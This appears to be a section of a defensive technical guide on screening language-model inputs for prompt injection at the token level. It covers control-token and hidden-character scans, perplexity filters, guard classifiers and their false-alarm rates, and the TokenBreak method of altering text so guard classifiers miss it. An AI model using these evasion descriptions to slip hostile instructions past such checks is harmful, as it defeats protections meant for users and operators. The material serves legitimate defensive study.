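The third sign is the hardest to judge, because ordinary text also splits in odd places. Under cl100k_base, "rer" is the single token 38149, but with an apostrophe in front it becomes two tokens, 2351 and 81. The splitting pattern matches the apostrophe and "re" as a contraction, as in "they're", and leaves the last "r" on its own. Long numbers can also split unevenly. In GPT-2's vocabulary, a row of 16 zeros is one token, 25645, but a row of 17 is three tokens of eight, six and three zeros. Encoding a retyped copy is the quickest way to tell such cases from tampering, since a harmless split appears in both versions.

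Lists of glitch tokens should hold strings, not IDs, because the same ID can refer to different strings in different vocabularies. `encode_single_token` converts each string to its ID in the chosen encoding and raises a KeyError if the vocabulary has no such token. For example, " SolidGoldMagikarp" has an ID in GPT-2's vocabulary, but looking it up in GPT-4's raises the error.

### Other tools

tiktoken comes with seven encodings, all for OpenAI's models. For most open-weight models the natural choice is Hugging Face's tokenizers library, which loads the tokeniser file that comes with the model. Its fast tokenisers can return a start and an end position for every token, where tiktoken gives only the start. By default, the library converts control-token names without the error that tiktoken raises. It may also add a start-of-text token that was never in the message, unless the caller turns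 this off.

Printed tokens can look damaged when they are not. Byte-level vocabularies in GPT-2's style write each byte as a visible character. Visible ASCII characters and most bytes from A1 upwards keep their usual Latin symbols, and the rest are written with symbols from U+0100 onwards. A space appears as Ġ, the Cyrillic а as Ð°, and a zero-width space as âĢĭ. An analyst who knows this notation can search a vocabulary file directly for hidden characters.

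Tiktoken also has versions, or ports, for other programming languages. The test file *TiktokenTests.cs*, for Microsoft's .NET platform, shows a function that returns each token's ID, text and position together, which saves a step. But a port can differ from the original in small ways. Hackage's *Changelog for tiktoken-1.0.3* records that a Haskell version differed from OpenAI's in whether it counted the wide space used in Chinese and Japanese text (U+3000) as white space, and so split some text differently. The changelog warns that there may be other differences. Before relying on a port, an analyst can run OpenAI's published test strings through it and compare the IDs.

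Web viewers such as tiktokenizer colour each token of a pasted text and list the IDs. They are good for learning and quick checks but a poor choice for evidence, because the text has to pass through the clipboard, the result depends on how the site handles control-token names, and the message may be confidential.

For models with unpublished vocabularies, such as recent versions of Claude, the only tool may be the provider's token-counting endpoint, which returns a total but no token IDs. The analyst can still compare the counts for the original message and a retyped copy. With the toy vocabulary, the original invoice line would give 16 tokens and the retyped copy 9, so something in the original is unusual. Counting the line word by word would then show that the extra tokens come from "Tax" and "due". Splitting text can change the count by a token or so at each split, so only larger differences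 mean much. The count alone can't identify the hidden character, but listing the text's code points can, and this doesn't require a tokeniser.

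## What token-level checks catch and miss

An analyst takes several minutes to read one message token by token, so a service with millions of messages needs a program to screen them. Two numbers describe how well a check works. Its detection rate is the share of hostile inputs it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags.

### Checks with a definite answer

The simplest check encodes the message with control-token parsing enabled and looks for reserved IDs in the result. It takes one look-up per token and makes no statistical errors, as long as it uses the model's own vocabulary and its list of reserved IDs includes the tool and reasoning markers that developers often leave unflagged. A hit proves that the text contains a control token's name, but not that anyone meant harm. The check misses forged turns made of ordinary tokens.

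A scan for invisible characters takes just as little compute and is just as exact. A service can investigate nearly every tag character it finds, but zero-width characters need rules about context because many are legitimate. Yeung recommends inspecting both the raw text and the tokens, but gives no detection or false-alarm rates.

Checking for mixed scripts takes one look-up per character. The check misses words written entirely in lookalikes, and a crude version would also flag お誕生日おめでとう ("happy birthday"), because everyday Japanese mixes Chinese characters with two phonetic scripts. The program has to treat those three as one script, and it needs exceptions for cases such as a Latin brand name with a Russian ending.

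The false-alarm rate of a glitch-token check depends on which tokens are on its list. About 2% of the tokens in real conversations were glitch tokens by Li and colleagues' broad definition. If they occurred at random, 87% of 100-token messages would contain at least one (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), and the alarm would be useless. A list based on Land and Bartolo's stricter test should raise far fewer alarms. Even then, a hit gives more reason to distrust the model's answer than to suspect the sender.

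### Characters per token

Unusual text tends to break into short tokens, so a program can flag text that averages few characters per token. This check takes almost no extra computation, because the service has to tokenise the message anyway. In *Broken-Token*, Zychlinski and Kainan (2025) tested the idea on about 20,000 English prompts and on the same prompts in encodings such as Base64, a common way to write binary data as letters and digits.

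The researchers chose a threshold for each of four tokenisers, from 2.69 characters per token for Qwen 3 to 2.92 for GPT-4o. Accuracy was at least 99.1% for every tokeniser and encoding. For GPT-4o it was 99.6% on four of the five encodings, which suggests that the same harmless prompts caused most of the errors each time. Each of these tests had about as many harmless prompts as encoded ones, so the false-alarm rate was probably around 0.8%. They chose the thresholds using the same prompts they tested them on, so accuracy on new text may be a little lower.

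The thresholds suit English prose. These are the figures for four texts under GPT-4o's tokeniser:

| Text | Characters | Tokens | Characters per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passage from an English speech | 613 | 128 | 4.8 |
| The same passage in a simple cipher | 613 | 294 | 2.1 |
| 2 + 2 = 4 | 9 | 7 | 1.3 |
| お誕生日おめでとう | 9 | 8 | 1.1 |

The sum and the birthday greeting look more suspicious than the cipher. Emoji can score even lower. Under GPT-4's older vocabulary, a thumbs-up is one character but three tokens. Source code also contains many short pieces like those in the sum, including operators, brackets and abbreviated names. Zychlinski and Kainan took their prompts from seven English collections, none of them devoted to code, so the 0.8% false-alarm rate can't be assumed to hold for a coding assistant.

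For other languages, they add GPT-2's tokeniser, which breaks most non-Latin characters into several tokens. Each token prints as at least one character when decoded alone, so the decoded tokens have more characters in total than the original text. The three characters 你好吗 take six tokens, so the ratio of decoded to original characters is at least 2, while for ordinary English it is 1. A program can then apply the threshold only where the ratio is 1. This avoids false alarms on Chinese and Arabic but leaves encoded text in those languages unchecked. Invisible characters also break into several tokens and raise the ratio, so the program should scan for them before it exempts a message.

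The share of tokens that hold only part of a character has the same weakness. It was 31% (5 of 16) in the tampered invoice line and 35% (6 of 17) in the harmless Chinese sentence from OpenAI's tests. This measure is useful mainly where a service knows which language to expect.

An average over a whole message can hide a short encoded passage, so Zychlinski and Kainan also slide a window of five tokens along the text. But each window adds a chance of a false alarm, and a long message has many windows. If one window in 1,000 looked odd by chance, about 18% of harmless 1,000-token messages would contain an odd one, even counting only the 200 non-overlapping windows.

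### Perplexity filters

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of t tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/t) × the sum of log p over all tokens)

where p is the probability the model gave each token before seeing it. If four tokens had probabilities of 1/2, 1/8, 1/2 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

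In 2023, researchers proposed perplexity filters to catch attack strings that a search program assembles token by token and that usually look like gibberish. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) set the filter's threshold just high enough to pass a collection of plainly worded harmful requests. The filter stopped at least 99% of the gibberish strings for each of five models. It also flagged 6% of ordinary instructions on average, and a version that scored ten tokens at a time flagged 9%.

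Measuring perplexity over a window helps because normal text dilutes a short strange passage. Suppose a prompt has 180 normal tokens with a probability of 1/10 each, followed by 20 strange ones with a probability of 1/1,000 each. The whole prompt has a perplexity of about 16, not far above the 10 of the normal part, but a window inside the strange part has a perplexity of 1,000.

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, found that some harmless prompts had perplexity ten times higher than the attacks. Many of these prompts were very short, or contained code, mathematics, misspellings or words from other languages. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on both perplexity and length. It caught 355 of 359 machine-made attacks and none of the 23 written by people.

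Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) later found the same split in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, which tested a filter on e-mails read by Google's Gemini 1.5 models. The filter caught between 68% and 90% of gibberish attacks with a false-alarm rate of 1% or less, but did poorly on readable ones. They note that it may need little extra computation, since a model can calculate the required probabilities as it runs.

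Attackers have also adapted. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) in effect describes low perplexity as a condition that attacks must now meet. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) reports a perplexity test on hostile documents planted in collections that an AI system searches before it answers. The test measured AUC, the probability that a random planted document scores higher than a random genuine one, so 0.5 is chance level. The AUC was 0.548 and 0.760 for two general collections and 0.197 for a financial one. The planted financial documents were more fluent than the genuine ones, with an average perplexity of 11.4 against 20.1, so a perplexity filter would have removed the wrong documents.

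*Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* describes a method that scores individual tokens in context and marks the suspicious part of a prompt. This shows an analyst where to look, but the method also relies on perplexity, so it finds little to mark in a fluent attack.

### Splitting the input again

Jain and colleagues also tried splitting each prompt into different tokens before the model received it, hoping to break attack strings that depend on exact token IDs. They used BPE-dropout to skip 40% of the merges. The success rate of gibberish attacks fell from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco, but rose from 70% to 78% on Falcon. Vicuna's answers also got worse, winning 47.6% of comparisons on a standard benchmark instead of 54.4%. The splitting also weakened refusals of plain harmful requests slightly, which fits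 the later finding that safety training covers unusual segmentations less well.

A program can instead test a text by running the model on it twice, once with the canonical tokens and once with a different segmentation, and raising an alarm if the answers differ. This should expose a glitch token or an attack string that works only with particular token IDs. The test's detection rate seems to be unmeasured, but the accuracy a model loses on harmless text when the segmentation changes gives a minimum for the false alarm rate, since each lost correct answer is a changed answer.

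On Ghosh and Jyothi's multilingual science questions, random segmentation lowered accuracy by 6.7 percentage points in Qwen3-8B and by 17.6 in Llama 3.1 8B. Since these drops reflect correct answers that became wrong, a check that flags changed answers would have flagged at least that share of these harmless questions. The real share must be higher, because some wrong answers would have changed too. Languages that split into more tokens were more sensitive, and even in English, models were more likely to answer incorrectly when questions had more tokens per word.

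The test also doubles the computation and needs token-ID access. With free-form answers, something has to judge whether two differently worded replies really disagree.

### A hundred false alarms for every attack

Suppose one input in 10,000 is hostile, and a check detects 95% of hostile inputs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Out of a million inputs:

| | Hostile | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 |
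| Passed | 5 | 989,901 |

The check raises about 105 false alarms for every true detection. An analyst who spent one minute on each alarm would need 168 hours to find the 95 attacks. Even perfect detection would only lower the ratio to 100 to 1. To get one false alarm per detection, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500. The ratio depends heavily on how common attacks are. If one input in 100 were hostile, the original check would already give about one false alarm per detection.

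Requiring two checks to agree would remove some false alarms, but the same harmless inputs tend to fail both. Source code, for example, can have both short tokens and high perplexity. If the errors of two such checks were independent, about 100 false alarms and 90 detections would remain, but the overlap would leave more false alarms than that. Requiring agreement would also miss any attack that triggers only one check.

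False alarms are a bigger problem for agents because agents read many tool results during one task. If each task reads 20 results and each result has a 1% chance of a false alarm, about 18% of harmless tasks will stop at least once.

The 1,472 harmless prompts in *PIDS-Bench* (2026) all concern topics likely to confuse a detector, such as security or system prompts. An operator has to know how common such text is in its traffic before it can use published false-alarm rates to estimate its own.

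### Hostile instructions in ordinary words

A token-level check cannot tell whether "Please pay this invoice to the new account" came from a supplier or a thief. The tokens are the same either way, with normal spelling, one script and no reserved IDs. The difference is who wrote the sentence and whether the user wants the payment made.

A guard classifier, a separate model that screens inputs, can at least take the meaning of the words into account. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen guards on the tool results of two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, and on BIPIA, a benchmark of injected instructions in e-mails, tables and code. The second column of the table below shows false alarms on AgentDojo at each guard's default setting. The other columns show how many attacks each guard caught after Liu adjusted it to a 1% false-alarm rate.

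| Guard | Harmless results flagged | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

PIGuard gave its maximum score, 1.00, to a message confirming that a password had been updated, and its false alarms would have stopped 60% of harmless AgentDojo tasks. Its excellent BIPIA result probably comes from training on 1,116 full BIPIA inputs. The guards' ranks on BIPIA and AgentDojo were almost uncorrelated (0.01). Liu used fixed attacks and considers the detection rates upper bounds, since an attacker could adapt to a particular guard.

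Large models also raise false alarms. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested frontier models as detectors on web pages, and even the one with the lowest false-alarm rate, Claude Opus 5.5, flagged about 4 to 5% of harmless pages.

### When the guard receives different tokens

A guard usually has its own tokeniser, so a word that is one token for the guard may be three for the model it protects. If the guard learned to recognise an attack from particular tokens, an attack with the same meaning but different tokens may get past it. *The TokenBreak Attack* (Evans, Schulz and Yeung, 2025) found that an attacker can alter a text so that some guards miss it while the target model still understands it.

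Whether a guard was vulnerable depended on its tokeniser, which usually comes with the model family:

| Model family | Tokeniser | Vulnerable? |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, DistilBERT | WordPiece | yes |
| RoBERTa | BPE | yes |
| DeBERTa-v2, DeBERTa-v3 | Unigram | no |

WordPiece takes the longest token in its vocabulary that matches the start of the word, whereas BPE follows a merge order. Unigram gives every token a probability and picks the segmentation whose token probabilities have the highest product. If "lower" had a probability of 0.001, "low" 0.02 and "er" 0.03, Unigram would keep "lower" whole, because 0.02 × 0.03 is 0.0006, which is less than 0.001. Unigram compares segmentations of the whole word, so an unusual beginning is less likely to determine how the rest splits.

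Evans and colleagues recommend guards with Unigram tokenisers, against which the attack never worked. For teams that must keep another kind, the accompanying paper, *TokenBreak* (2025), describes a defence that remaps the tokens, which cut the attack's success rate from 33.09% to 12.63%. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the researchers also advise training the guard on examples of such tricks and logging its mistakes to look for patterns. Meta modified the tokeniser of its own guard to resist such attacks, according to the guard's model card, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*.

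The tokeniser alone is a poor basis for choosing a guard. ProtectAI v2 and PIGuard both belong to the DeBERTa-v3 family, which resists this attack, but they caught almost none of the AgentDojo injections in Liu's test. A guard that uses Unigram also splits the same text into different tokens than a chat model that uses BPE.

### Whether screening is worth the effort

The exact checks are easy to justify because they take almost no compute and find reserved IDs and hidden characters that a human reviewer would miss. The argument for guards is that many attackers make little effort. *Prompt Guard 86M*, Meta's model card for an earlier guard, points out that casual attackers reuse well-known phrases, and that a successful attack has to defeat both the guard and the model behind it.

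A separate check can help even when it uses the same model. *BrowseSafe++* compared how models handled an injection during a task with how they handled it when asked only to detect it. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection during the task, it flagged the same injection in the detection test.

The objection to screening is that it takes time and attention away from limiting what a model may do. Every signal depends on how the attacker writes, which the attacker can change. Shi and colleagues found that many defences with good results on fixed attacks failed against adapted ones. The strongest defence they tested compared the model's proposed action with the user's request, without looking at the untrusted text. It would raise an alarm if the model tried to send an e-mail when the user had asked for a summary. It can miss a hostile action that resembles the request, such as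 forwarding messages to the wrong address.

Strict permissions prevent the actions they rule out, however innocent the instruction looks. An assistant without access to payments, for example, can't make a payment. Developers should therefore set these limits before they tune a perplexity threshold. The exact checks can run on every input. The statistical signals are better used to select inputs for a slower check or the user's confirmation than to block messages outright.
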